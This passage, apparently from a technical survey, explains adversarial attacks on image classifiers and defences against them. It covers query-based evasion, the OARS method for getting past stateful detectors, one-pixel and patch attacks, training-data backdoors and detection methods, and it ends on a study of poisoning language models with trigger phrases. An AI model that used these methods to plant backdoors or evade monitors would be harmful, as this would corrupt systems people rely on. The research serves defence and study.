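In the same test, HopSkipJump took a median of 12,625 queries using only labels, close to the number NES needed with all the scores. The Boundary Attack did better than in its own paper because it could stop once the change was within the budget. ECO, an attack that needs scores and searches a finite set of changes instead of estimating a gradient, took only 3,066. On a CIFAR-10 network, HopSkipJump needed 957 queries and ECO needed 760.

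*ADBA* (2024) removed another query-heavy step from label-only attacks. Many of them compare two directions by finding the exact distance to the border along each, which takes a series of queries. ADBA instead tries both directions at the same distance and, if only one fools the model, keeps that one. In experiments on six image classifiers, it achieved higher success rates when the number of queries was limited.

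### Looking for runs of similar queries

All these attacks send many nearly identical images, which ordinary customers rarely do. A stateful detector stores past queries and checks for this pattern. Steven Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed the first one in 2019. It uses a neural network to turn each query into a list of numbers that represents its appearance, and bans an account whose new query is too close to 50 earlier ones. But attackers can open more accounts. When Li and colleagues simulated this on CIFAR-10, the detector flagged less than 2% of the attack queries, and five attacks still succeeded 78% to 100% of the time.

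Their own detector, Blacklight, compares each query with those from all accounts and rejects any that match. It gives each image a fingerprint as follows:

1. Round the pixel values coarsely, in steps of 50, so that tiny changes disappear.
2. Write the values in one long row and take every run of 20 neighbouring values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,053 such runs.
3. Put each run through a hash function, which turns it into a number that looks random. A secret value mixed into the calculation keeps attackers from predicting the result.
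4. Keep the 50 highest numbers as the fingerprint.

Changing one pixel value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 runs, so two similar images usually share most of their fingerprints. Blacklight rejects a query if more than 25 of its 50 numbers match those of an earlier query. With this threshold, it wrongly rejected fewer than 0.1% of ordinary images.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on four data sets. It detected most attacks after 2 to 7 queries and the Boundary Attack after 19 to 48. When it rejected the queries it detected, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Blacklight regularly deletes its records to save space, so an attacker could wait for the next deletion after every rejection, but with daily deletions the fastest attack would take about three years. Blacklight did worse when the attacker could make larger changes, detecting only 40% of Boundary and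 HopSkipJump attacks at four times the usual limit.

### OARS: learning from rejections

An attacker can also learn about the detector from each rejection. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) uses this in a method called OARS, which it adds to six existing attacks. OARS first sends test queries to estimate how different two images must be for the detector to accept both. It then runs the attack with queries spaced that far apart, and replaces each rejected query with a new random one. For NES, this means using a larger σ, which makes the gradient estimate less accurate but lets the queries get past the detector.

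In the tests, the six unmodified attacks never got past Blacklight. Randomly rotating, shifting and zooming each query, an older way to hide the similarity between queries, let the Square Attack succeed on 14% to 33% of images but hardly helped the others. With OARS, many of the attacks succeeded most of the time. The table shows success rates on 100 images and, in brackets, the average number of queries in successful attempts.

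| Attack with OARS | What the attacker sees | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES (targeted) | Scores | 99% (1,540) | 100% (10,551) |
| Square Attack | Scores | 93% (218) | 84% (173) |
| HopSkipJump (targeted) | Labels | 82% (1,615) | 50% (27,620) |
| SurFree | Labels | 81% (145) | 93% (1,006) |
| Boundary Attack | Labels | 98% (3,302) | 38% (4,262) |

The Square Attack changes randomly placed squares of the image and keeps the changes that raise the loss. SurFree tries random directions to find a nearer part of the border. Neither attack needs a cluster of similar queries to estimate a gradient, so both are easier to hide. On ImageNet, SurFree succeeded 71% of the time even when it only replaced rejected queries, without first measuring the detector's limits.

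Blacklight made attacks only slightly more expensive. On CIFAR-10, NES needed about 900 queries without a defence and about 1,500 with one, a difference of less than a dollar at commercial prices. The largest extra cost was about $18, for a targeted HopSkipJump attack on ImageNet. Attacks could get past the detector by Steven Chen, Carlini and Wagner without OARS. The Square Attack needed an average of 2 accounts, and HopSkipJump needed 21.

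Feng and colleagues tried several fixes. A stricter threshold for Blacklight raised its false alarm rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. When they replaced its fingerprints with two well-known image-matching methods, NES succeeded 99% and 96% of the time. The Square Attack succeeded 95% of the time against Blacklight combined with another detector, PIHA. They also considered returning random labels instead of rejections, so that attackers would not know when they had been detected, but a customer who sent the same picture twice might then get a wrong answer for an unaltered image.

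### Detecting patterns over time

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) starts from a different weakness of Blacklight, which is that it can mistake ordinary customers for attackers when they send similar images. A security camera, for example, produces long runs of almost identical frames. When Lee and colleagues included such frames in the traffic, Blacklight's false positive rate rose to 31% on CIFAR-10 and 42% on ImageNet.

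Their detector first collects runs of similar queries, then checks how the model's scores change during each run. In an attack, each query depends on the previous answers, so the score of the original class tends to drift in one direction. In the camera frames, that score should vary without a pattern. The Ljung-Box test, a standard statistical test for correlation over time, distinguishes the two. Because this second check removes false alarms, the first can be stricter about similarity. The detector also rounds pixel values partly at random, which makes its limits harder for an attacker to measure.

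Across five attacks, the new detector found an average of 100% of the attack queries in both data sets, with false positive rates of 0% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet. In a separate test, it flagged none of 200 runs of successive camera frames. Both tests used the same few camera feeds, and scores may well drift in other videos, such as when an object slowly moves into view.

The evidence that this detector withstands OARS is weak. Lee and colleagues tested only its similarity check, on 20 images from each data set, with HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack. Neither attack succeeded within 50,000 queries. But in the same experiment OARS also failed every time against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of 82% and 98% for the same two attacks. The new test may have used a weaker version of OARS or a tighter limit on the changes, and this detector might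 do worse against OARS as originally tested.

The detector also needs at least 15 similar queries before it can test for a pattern over time, and on average it took about 20 on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet to identify an attack. An adversarial example that transfers from a surrogate needs only one query, and some untargeted attacks need only a few. In Feng and colleagues' tests with PIHA, the ordinary Square Attack fooled a CIFAR-10 classifier on 29% of images, after an average of three queries.

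## How little of an image must be changed?

Most of the attacks described so far change every pixel slightly. An L0 attack limits how many pixels change but not by how much, so a pixel can go from black to white. In 2017, researchers at Kyushu University used an L0 attack that changes only one pixel.

### Choosing pixels with a saliency map

The best-known early L0 attack is JSMA, the attack that Suciu and colleagues later used to compare gaps in an attacker's knowledge. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, gave each pixel i a score for how much brightening it would help a chosen wrong class t:

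S[i] = (∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ) · | Σ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ |, summing over all classes j ≠ t

Fⱼ is the network's output for class j. The first factor measures how fast the target's output rises as the pixel gets brighter, and the second measures how fast the other outputs fall in total. The score is zero if the target's output would fall or the total of the others would rise.

Few single pixels both raise the target's output and lower the other outputs, so the attack looks for pairs. Suppose brightening one pixel raises the target's output at a rate of 5 and the other outputs at 0.1, while brightening a second lowers the target's output at a rate of 0.5 and the other outputs at 6. Neither pixel qualifies alone, but together they raise the target's output at a rate of 4.5 and lower the others at 5.9, for a score of about 26.6 (4.5 × 5.9). The attack sets the best pair to full intensity, recomputes the derivatives and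 repeats until the network gives the target label or too many pixels have changed.

On MNIST the attack produced the chosen label 97.10% of the time and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784. It needs the network's weights.

### Searching for one pixel

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, used only the model's confidence scores, as ZOO and NES do. They solved

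maximise fₜ(x + e) subject to ‖e‖₀ ≤ d

where fₜ is the probability of the target class, e is the perturbation and d is the number of pixels it may change, here 1. A candidate solution is a list of five numbers: the pixel's two coordinates and its new values for red, green and blue. To search for a good candidate they used differential evolution, an optimisation method that improves a whole population of candidates and needs no gradient:

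1. Draw 400 candidates at random.
2. For each one, make a "child" from three randomly chosen members of the population: child = c₁ + 0.5 · (c₂ − c₃).
3. Query the model with each child's pixel. The child replaces its parent if it scores better.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for up to 100 generations, or until the target's probability passes 90%.

For example, let c₁ be (10, 20, 200, 30, 40), c₂ be (14, 8, 255, 0, 90) and c₃ be (6, 12, 155, 60, 10). Half the difference between c₂ and c₃ is (4, −2, 50, −30, 40), so the child is (14, 18, 250, 0, 80), a nearby pixel with a redder colour. These differences are large while the candidates are far apart, so the search covers the whole picture, and they shrink as the candidates gather around a good pixel.

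One search takes at most 400 + 100 × 400 = 40,400 queries. For most of their CIFAR-10 results, Su and colleagues ran nine searches per image, one for each wrong class, and counted the untargeted attack as successful if any of them worked. This allows up to 363,600 queries per image. Producing an adversarial image took between 12,400 and 20,000 queries on average, depending on the network.

In the final version of the paper, the attack moved 67.97% of CIFAR-10 test images to at least one wrong class, and the networks' average confidence in the wrong label was 74.03%. For ImageNet, the figures were 16.04% and 22.91%. The ImageNet success rate comes from only 105 images, or about 17 successes, all against AlexNet, which labelled just 57.3% of ordinary test images correctly. An earlier version reported 41.22% on 600 other ImageNet images. Su and colleagues note that the resizing method can affect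 the rate.

### Why the CIFAR-10 figure fell

The first version, from October 2017, gave 73.8% as its main figure for CIFAR-10, and the figure fell with each revision. The table shows the untargeted success rate on each network.

| Version | All-convolutional network | Network in Network | VGG16 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 73.8% | Not tested | Not tested | 73.8% |
| Second | 73.80% | 73.04% | 66.08% | 70.97% |
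| Third | 68.71% | 72.85% | 63.53% | 68.36% |
| Final | 68.71% | 71.66% | 63.53% | 67.97% |
| Final, original test set | 22.60% | 35.20% | 31.40% | 29.73% |

The first drop came from averaging over three networks, one of which, VGG16, was harder to fool. The second came from lower rates on all three networks. The third version used 500 images per network, while the first used 1,000, and rates from samples of that size can move by a few points by chance. The last drop came from a new figure for one network.

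The bottom row matters more than any of these revisions. According to the final version, the 67.97% comes from a test set on the competition site Kaggle, which contains blurred, rotated and clipped pictures and some with bad pixels. The set also includes images that the network had already labelled wrongly, and Su and colleagues treated those wrong labels as the true ones. When they used the original CIFAR-10 test set and only images that the network labelled correctly, the attack succeeded on fewer than a third of them. They had also retrained the networks with small changes, but attribute the lower rates mainly to the networks' higher accuracy and confidence on clean images.

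The first version gives the fairest comparison of pixel counts, because it tested them all on one network. Changing one pixel fooled the network on 73.8% of images, three pixels on 82.0% and five on 87.3%. When the attack had to produce a chosen wrong label, the rates were 23.46%, 35.52% and 42.78%. In the final version, changing three pixels appears to work slightly better than changing five (86.53% against 86.34%), but the figures come from different networks.

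### How small is a one-pixel change?

One pixel is about 0.1% of a CIFAR-10 image and holds 3 of its 3,072 values. The one-pixel attack may give that pixel any colour, and on the CIFAR-10 networks it shifted each colour value by an average of 123 to 145 on the 0-to-255 scale, whereas a budget of 8/255 allows a shift of at most 8. The average change was at least 0.84 in L2 distance, about half as large as shifting every value in the image by 8/255. *Lp-norm Distortion-Efficient Adversarial Attack* (2024) states that L0 attacks change single pixels so strongly that people can see the changes. An attacker who can edit the file also has little reason to stop at one pixel, so the attack matters more as a way to study networks than as a practical threat.

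Su and colleagues argued that their result weakens Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation, in which many small changes add up. In the earlier example of a linear model, shifting every value by 8/255 moved the score by 0.96, but even the largest possible change to one pixel would move it by only 0.03. A single pixel can therefore flip a label only if the network is unusually sensitive to it or the image is already close to a border between classes. A network can be vulnerable to both kinds of change, so the one-pixel result does not contradict the linear explanation.

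Many of the images were probably close to a border between classes. Setting random pixels to random colours fooled the all-convolutional network on 49.70% of the Kaggle images, Network in Network on 41.72% and VGG16 on 15.57%. Su and colleagues give the number of random tries per image as 100 in one place and 80,000 in another, so it is hard to tell how much differential evolution added. The wrong labels also followed a pattern, in that a cat was easily mislabelled as a dog but hardly ever as a car.

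### Sparse attacks since then

Differential evolution misses many changes that would work. *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness* (Hong, Yang and colleagues, 2025) allowed a change to just one input value, such as the red value of one pixel. Its method runs the network as an ordinary program and records the conditions that decide which branches it takes. It then uses a constraint solver to find an input that would take a different branch. With 15 minutes for each of 500 image-model pairs, it changed the label in 60% of cases, compared with 15% for differential evolution. The solver needs full access to the network, and three of the five models were small transformers built for the study.

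Such tests are still rare. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 32 studies and found that most still use differential evolution and many rely on small, simple data sets. It calls for more work on transformers.

Attacks that are allowed to change a few more pixels are far more reliable. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) measured this with a standard set of three attacks: two that use gradients and a random search called Sparse-RS. An image counted as broken if any of the three succeeded.

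| Network | Pixels changed | Share of the image | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 3 | 0.3% | 20.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 5 | 0.5% | 5.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 10 | 1% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L-infinity attacks (five networks) | 20 | 2% | 5.2% to 8.9% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against sparse attacks (two networks) | 20 | 2% | 35.2% and 61.3% |
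| ImageNet, ordinary training | 50 | 0.1% | 2.6% |

An attacker who changes fifty pixels of an ImageNet picture can make an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassify it almost every time. Fifty pixels is the same fraction of that picture as one pixel is of a CIFAR-10 picture, but the larger picture gives the attacker many more sets of pixels to choose from. The fraction of the image that changes is therefore a poor guide to how hard an attack is.

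Adversarial training against L-infinity attacks helps when the attacker may change only a few pixels. When the attacker could change five pixels, one network trained this way kept 44.3% accuracy, compared with 5.7% for the ordinary network. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) likewise finds that attacks on adversarially trained models generally have to change more pixels. At 20 pixels most of the benefit is gone, and only training against sparse attacks still protects many images.

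Gradients are less useful here than for PGD because changing a pixel completely is a large step. If the attack changes one pixel by v, and g is the gradient for that pixel, then

| actual change in margin − g · v | ≤ λC/2

The margin is the lead of the correct class over the next best, C is the number of colour channels, and λ measures how sharply the gradient changes as the pixel changes. If λ is large, the prediction g · v can be badly wrong. On the ImageNet models, predicted and actual changes had almost no correlation (between −0.21 and 0.04). The paper's attack therefore uses the gradient to choose which pixels to try swapping and their new colours, but keeps a swap only if the true margin falls. When it kept every swap, the attack failed on between 9 and 29 percentage points more images.

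The choice of attack also affects how robust a defence appears. The network that kept 35.2% accuracy would have appeared to keep about 75% if it had been tested with only the two gradient attacks. It had been trained against the same kind of gradient attack, and the random search revealed the lower figure. Such training also takes a lot of computation, and *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports that the usual shortcut, training on a one-step attack, fails because one step picks poor pixel locations.

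A detector could look for sparse changes instead. *USAD* (2026) reports near-perfect detection of gradient-based attacks that changed 10 to 100 pixels, but it did not test attacks on one to five pixels.

### Averaging over viewpoints

A person who cannot edit the image file may still be able to alter the object in front of the camera. The change then has to survive different angles, distances and lighting, which ordinary adversarial examples often do not. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved this with expectation over transformation, which optimises the average result over many random views:

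maximise over x′: average over t of [ log P(yₜ | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

Each t is a transformation such as a rotation, a change of brightness or added camera noise, and yₜ is the label the attacker wants. The distance d measures how different the altered and original objects look after the transformation, in a colour space designed to match human vision. At each step, the attack samples new transformations, computes the gradient through each and takes a step along the average. Suppose one change raises the target's log-probability by 3 from the front but lowers it by 2 from the left and from the right. Its average effect is −0.33, so the attack favours a change that gains 1 from all three views.

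For a solid object, x is the texture (the pattern of colours on its surface), and t draws the object from a random viewpoint. With the viewpoint and lighting fixed, each pixel is a weighted sum of texture values plus a constant, so its gradient is easy to compute. Athalye and colleagues tested 200 textures on ten simulated objects, and Inception v3 gave the chosen label in 83.4% of random views on average.

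They then made a turtle and a baseball with a colour 3D printer, after adding printing errors to the list of transformations. In 100 photographs of each, the network labelled the turtle a rifle 82 times and the baseball an espresso 59 times. It recognised the turtle in only 2 photographs, though it always recognised an unaltered print. The attack used the network's weights and changed the pattern over the whole surface. Athalye and colleagues also found that an example generally needs a larger change to work across a wider range of views.

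### Patches and stickers

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, gave up on hiding the change and confined it to one region. They optimised a patch p that an attacker can print and place in any scene:

maximise over p: average over x, l and t of log P(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t))

The function A pastes the patch into picture x at location l after a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of size, and ŷ is the label the attacker chose. Because the average also covers many pictures, the attacker does not need to know what else will be in the camera's view.

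In the best-known demonstration, VGG16 classified a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. With a small printed sticker (an adversarial patch) beside the banana, it classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence. Brown and colleagues suggest that because a classifier must give one label even to a picture of several things, it learns to label the most prominent one, and that the patch is more prominent to the network than any real object. In their tests, a patch worked much better than a pasted photograph of a real toaster.

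They had trained the sticker on five networks, including VGG16. A patch trained on four networks could also fool a fifth, but against a phone app they hadn't trained on, it worked only when it filled a large part of the picture. They had not optimised the colours for printing, which may explain some of the difference.

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Their classifier gave the wrong label they had chosen in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames filmed from a moving vehicle. A classifier only names what is in a picture, while an object detector must also find each object in the scene. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), another group showed that the leading detectors of the time were not fooled by these signs, so the result does not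 show that a self-driving car would have missed them. *DPatch* (2018) then designed patches for object detectors directly. (A sticker can also serve as the trigger for a backdoor.)

Brown and colleagues optimised their patches using the networks' weights, but later attackers did not need them. *PatchCleanser* (2021) describes a black-box method based on reinforcement learning, and Sparse-RS can also produce patches.

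A single mask can cover a patch, unlike pixels scattered across an image. Certified defences use this to prove that no patch up to a given size can change certain answers. They mask one part of the image after another and classify each masked version. If the masks are large enough and their positions leave no gaps, at least one hides the patch completely. When all the masked versions get the same label, the patch cannot be the cause, because the version that hides it also gets that label. PatchCleanser is a certified defence for any image classifier. PatchCensor, which Hong and colleagues cite in 2025 as a current method for vision transformers, hides parts of the image by changing the model's attention masks, which control what parts of the image the model can use.

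The proof holds only for patches that fit under a mask, and each image requires many runs of the model. Larger masks cover larger patches but also hide more of the object, which makes the model less likely to give the same prediction for every masked version. Fifty pixels scattered over a photograph would not fit under any small mask, so a certificate against patches does not cover the sparse attacks that defeat ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

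## How is a hidden trigger planted during training?

A sticker needs a carefully computed pattern to fool a classifier that was trained without tampering. An attacker who can tamper with training can use a plain yellow Post-it note instead, because the model can be trained to respond to the note however the attacker wants.

To plant such a backdoor, the attacker adds the same small pattern, the trigger, to some training images and gives them a wrong label. Training lowers the loss on both these images and the unmodified ones. A network with enough capacity can fit both groups by classifying ordinary images normally and giving the attacker's label whenever the trigger appears. Ordinary test images do not contain the trigger, so the network's accuracy on them hardly changes. A backdoor result therefore needs to include both the accuracy on clean inputs and the attack success rate on inputs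 with the trigger.

### BadNets: a dishonest trainer

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considered a user who pays someone else to train a network. The user specifies the architecture, receives the weights and accepts them if the network is accurate enough on images that the trainer has never seen. The trainer can change the data, the training settings and the weights, but not the architecture. If the trainer could change the architecture, they could add a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the normal answer. Gu and colleagues tested whether poisoned data could produce the same behaviour in the user's architecture.

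On MNIST, their trigger was a single bright pixel or a small pattern in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original digits. They first trained networks to classify one digit as another whenever the pixel appeared, and tried all 90 pairs of digits. The error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at least 99.91% of digits with the trigger got the attacker's label. They then trained a network to classify every digit with the trigger as the following digit, so that a 3 became a 4. This worked 99.44% of the time on average, and the error rate on clean digits was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a network trained only on clean images. The attack worked with only 10% of the training images poisoned.

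They then attacked a system that finds American traffic signs in photographs taken from a car and sorts them into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The trigger was a picture about the size of a Post-it note.

| Trigger | Accuracy on clean signs | Stop signs with the trigger read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 90.0% | Not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
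| Bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

The network with the bomb trigger recognised only 76.3% of clean speed-limit signs, compared with 88.3% for the network without a backdoor. This drop doesn't show in the averages, but a user who checked each class separately might have become suspicious. The researchers also put a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. A backdoored network labelled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence.

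A backdoor can also survive when a user adapts the network to a new task. Gu and colleagues kept the layers that compute image features and trained new final layers on clean photographs of Swedish signs. The Swedish task had different classes, so the attack only aimed to cause errors. To strengthen the attack, they found the neurons that responded only to the trigger and multiplied their input weights by 20 before passing the network on.

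| Network used as the starting point | Clean Swedish signs | Swedish signs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored and strengthened | 68.3% | 45.1% |

The paper's best-known result, an average accuracy drop of 25%, comes from the strengthened network and matches the gap between that network and the honestly trained one on signs with the trigger. Without strengthening, the trigger lowered accuracy by about 13 points. Strengthening also made the network less accurate on clean signs, which gives a careful user a reason to reject it.

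Users had few ways to check where a network came from. Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular collection of pre-trained networks. They found 22 entries without a checksum, a code for detecting changes to a file. Another entry had a checksum that did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned the mismatch.

### A few added photographs

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) considers a much weaker attacker, who does not control the training and knows neither the architecture nor the rest of the data, but can slip a few labelled photographs into the training set, as a dishonest employee might. The target was a face recognition network that learned from a collection of about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. An attack counted as successful only if the network gave the attacker's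 label with more than 85% confidence.

In the simplest version of the attack, the attacker labels five slightly noisy copies of one photograph with another person's name and adds them to the training data. In all ten trials, the trained network gave that name to the photograph and to every new noisy copy. Its accuracy on clean images stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%, compared with 97.83% without poisoning.

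That backdoor works only for one photograph. To make one that works for any face, Chen and colleagues blended a pattern k into each image x:

x′ = α · k + (1 − α) · x

The attacker can use a small α in the training images, so that people who inspect them notice nothing, and a larger α during the attack. With a random noise pattern, 115 poisoned images at α = 0.2 gave a 97.4% success rate at α = 0.5.

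A pair of glasses can also be the trigger. Adding 57 images of people wearing purple sunglasses to the training set gave a success rate of about 90%. Black-framed reading glasses cover less of the face and were harder to learn. When the researchers blended them faintly into the images, 57 images gave a success rate of only 7.25% in one test, but 577 were enough for over 90% with every pair they tried. Although 57 images are only about one in 10,000 of the training set, they were a much larger share of the images for the target person, because the set had fewer than 500 images per person on average.

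Real glasses gave less consistent results. Five people wore them in front of a camera, and the researchers tested each person on a network whose training images showed only the other four wearing them. With sunglasses, 40 poisoned images were enough for the attack to succeed every time for two of the five people, but it still sometimes failed for the other three with 200 poisoned images.

### Altering a finished model

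Liu, Ma and colleagues (2017), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, assumed an attacker who downloads a finished network, alters it and publishes it again. This attacker has all the weights but none of the original training data. The attack has three steps:

1. Choose a region of the image for the trigger, and a neuron inside the network that responds strongly to that region. Adjust the pixels there until the neuron's output is very high. The resulting pattern is the trigger.
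2. Make substitute training data. For a face recognition network, start from an average face and adjust it until the network confidently recognises a given person. Repeat this for every person the network knows.
3. Retrain the layers after the chosen neuron on two copies of each substitute image: one without the trigger and with its own label, and one with the trigger and the attacker's label.

The attacker computes the trigger because an arbitrary logo usually has a weak effect on many neurons. Making the network respond to such a logo would take large weight changes that disturb its normal answers. On a face recognition network, the computed trigger raised the chosen neuron's output from 0 to 107, and the attack succeeded on 91.6% of images from the original data set. With a randomly chosen neuron, the output stayed at 0 and the success rate was 47.4%.

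The best version for faces succeeded on 95.5% of the original images and lowered clean accuracy from 75.4% to 72.8%. A similar attack on a speech recognition network always succeeded and lowered clean accuracy from 96% to 93%. The researchers worked on a laptop, and the slowest step, making the substitute faces, took about three and a half days.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Clean accuracy before and after | Attack success |
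|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, stop signs with a yellow square | Training data, settings and weights | 90.0%, 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, purple sunglasses | 57 added training images | 97.8%, 97.5% to 98.0% | About 90% |
| Trojaning attack, faces | The weights of a finished network | 75.4%, 72.8% | 95.5% |

The tasks differ too much for the success rates to show which attack is strongest. The attacks also call for different responses. An owner with clean data can replace an altered network by training a new one, but if the data are poisoned, any network trained on them may learn the backdoor.

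### Pruning idle neurons

Gu and colleagues had found neurons in their traffic sign network that responded only to the trigger. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, based a defence on this finding. The defender runs clean inputs through the network, measures how active each neuron in a late layer is, and deletes neurons, starting with the least active, until accuracy starts to fall. Liu and colleagues rebuilt versions of all three attacks and stopped pruning once accuracy had dropped by about 4%. Pruning cut the attacks' success rate from 99% to 0% on faces, from 77% to 13% on speech and from 98% to 35% on traffic signs.

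They then found a way for an attacker to defeat pruning. The attacker trains a clean network, deletes its idle neurons and trains the backdoor into the smaller network, so the same neurons process both clean inputs and the trigger. The attacker then restores the deleted neurons as decoys, adjusted so that they stay idle. A defender who prunes the network removes these decoys first because they are idle. In face recognition, the backdoor stopped working only after pruning had cut accuracy on clean inputs below 23%.

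Another option is to fine-tune the network briefly on clean data. This often fails against an ordinary backdoor, because neurons that are idle on clean inputs have almost no gradient and their weights hardly change. But fine-tuning can change the weights in the decoy attack, because clean inputs use the same neurons as the backdoor. Fine-pruning therefore prunes the network first and then fine-tunes it. The table shows the attack success rates.

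| Task and attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces, with decoys | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech, ordinary | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech, with decoys | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs, with decoys | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. The traffic sign attack was easier because it was untargeted, which partly explains the higher rates. The decoy attack targeted only pruning. For a backdoor to survive both pruning and fine-tuning, an attacker would need weights from which fine-tuning on clean data leads to a nearby solution that still contains the backdoor. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg could not rule out that such weights exist.

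### Finding the poisoned examples

A defender who has the training data can look for poisoned examples in it. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) relies on the fact that a poisoned class contains two groups. The images labelled "bird", for example, might include 5,000 birds and 250 aeroplanes with the trigger. The pixels vary too much to separate the groups, but the network learns to amplify the trigger because it is a strong clue to the label. The two groups therefore have different average features in a late layer of the network.

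For each class, the method computes the features R(xᵢ) of every image, subtracts their average R̄ and finds v, the direction in which the features vary most. Each image then gets a score:

τᵢ = ( (R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v )²

If the groups are far enough apart, v points roughly from one to the other, and the poisoned images get the highest scores. The defender deletes the images with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest. Tran and colleagues proved that this separates the groups if

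‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features of the two groups, σ² limits how much each group varies in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share of the class. If ε is 5%, the averages must be about 11σ apart. If it is 1%, they must be about 24σ apart, so the guarantee is harder to meet when there is less poison. The method may still work when the condition does not hold.

On CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned images were enough to plant a backdoor that made the network misclassify over 90% of test images with the trigger, while accuracy on clean images stayed normal at 92% to 93%. The defense removed many of the poisoned images, and often all of them. After retraining on the remaining images, the network rarely misclassified images with the trigger, and its error rate on them was within 1% of that of a network trained on clean data.

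The defender must guess the maximum number of poisoned images, and the method deletes 1.5 times that number from every class. With a maximum of 250, it would delete 3,750 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, nearly all of them clean. The method also fails when clean and poisoned images have similar features. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested it on poisoned images with correct-looking labels. The defender knew which class was poisoned and flagged 135 images in it. The class had 800 images, and 100 of them were poisoned. In most tests, the method found none of the poisoned images, and in one test it found almost half. Researchers still build on the method, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models that process program code.

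### Reconstructing the trigger

Someone who downloads a network usually does not have its training data. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, designed a test for this situation that needs only the network and some clean images. A backdoor gives the network a shortcut to the attacker's label, since one small pattern is enough to move any image there. For each label yₜ, the test searches for the smallest pattern that has this effect:

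minimise over m and Δ: ℓ( yₜ, f( (1 − m) · x + m · Δ ) ) + λ · |m|

Here f is the network, ℓ the loss and Δ a pattern of colours. The mask m sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, from 0 to 1, and |m| is the sum of these values. The search uses many clean images x and adjusts λ so that the pattern works on over 99% of them.

If one label needs a much smaller pattern than the others, it is probably the attacker's target. The test gives each label an index, which is the distance of its pattern size from the median size, divided by 1.4826 times the median of these distances. Suppose five labels need patterns of sizes 90, 95, 100, 105 and 20. The median is 95 and the median distance from it is 5, so the label with size 20 gets an index of 75 / (1.4826 × 5), or about 10. Wang and colleagues treated any unusually small pattern with an index above 2 as a sign of a backdoor.

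The test identified six backdoored networks, four made with the BadNets method and two with the Trojaning attack, and did not flag clean versions of the same networks. The patterns it found in the BadNets networks resembled the original triggers and were in the same place. Those it found in the Trojaning networks were less than a fifth of the original triggers' size and in a different place, which means that many patterns besides the attacker's could activate those backdoors. On one face recognition network, the test found the backdoored label but also flagged 23 labels that had no backdoor.

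Wang and colleagues also found that fine-pruning quickly reduced the accuracy of one of their traffic sign networks. Their own test assumes that the trigger is small and that most labels have no backdoor. The BadNets attack that changes each digit's label to the next digit violates the second assumption, because every label is a target and no single label receives all the images.

### How much poison does a language model need?

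Language models train on huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of this text, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would be an enormous number of documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on that percentage.

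The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mostly on about 20 tokens (pieces of words) per parameter. The largest model was therefore trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

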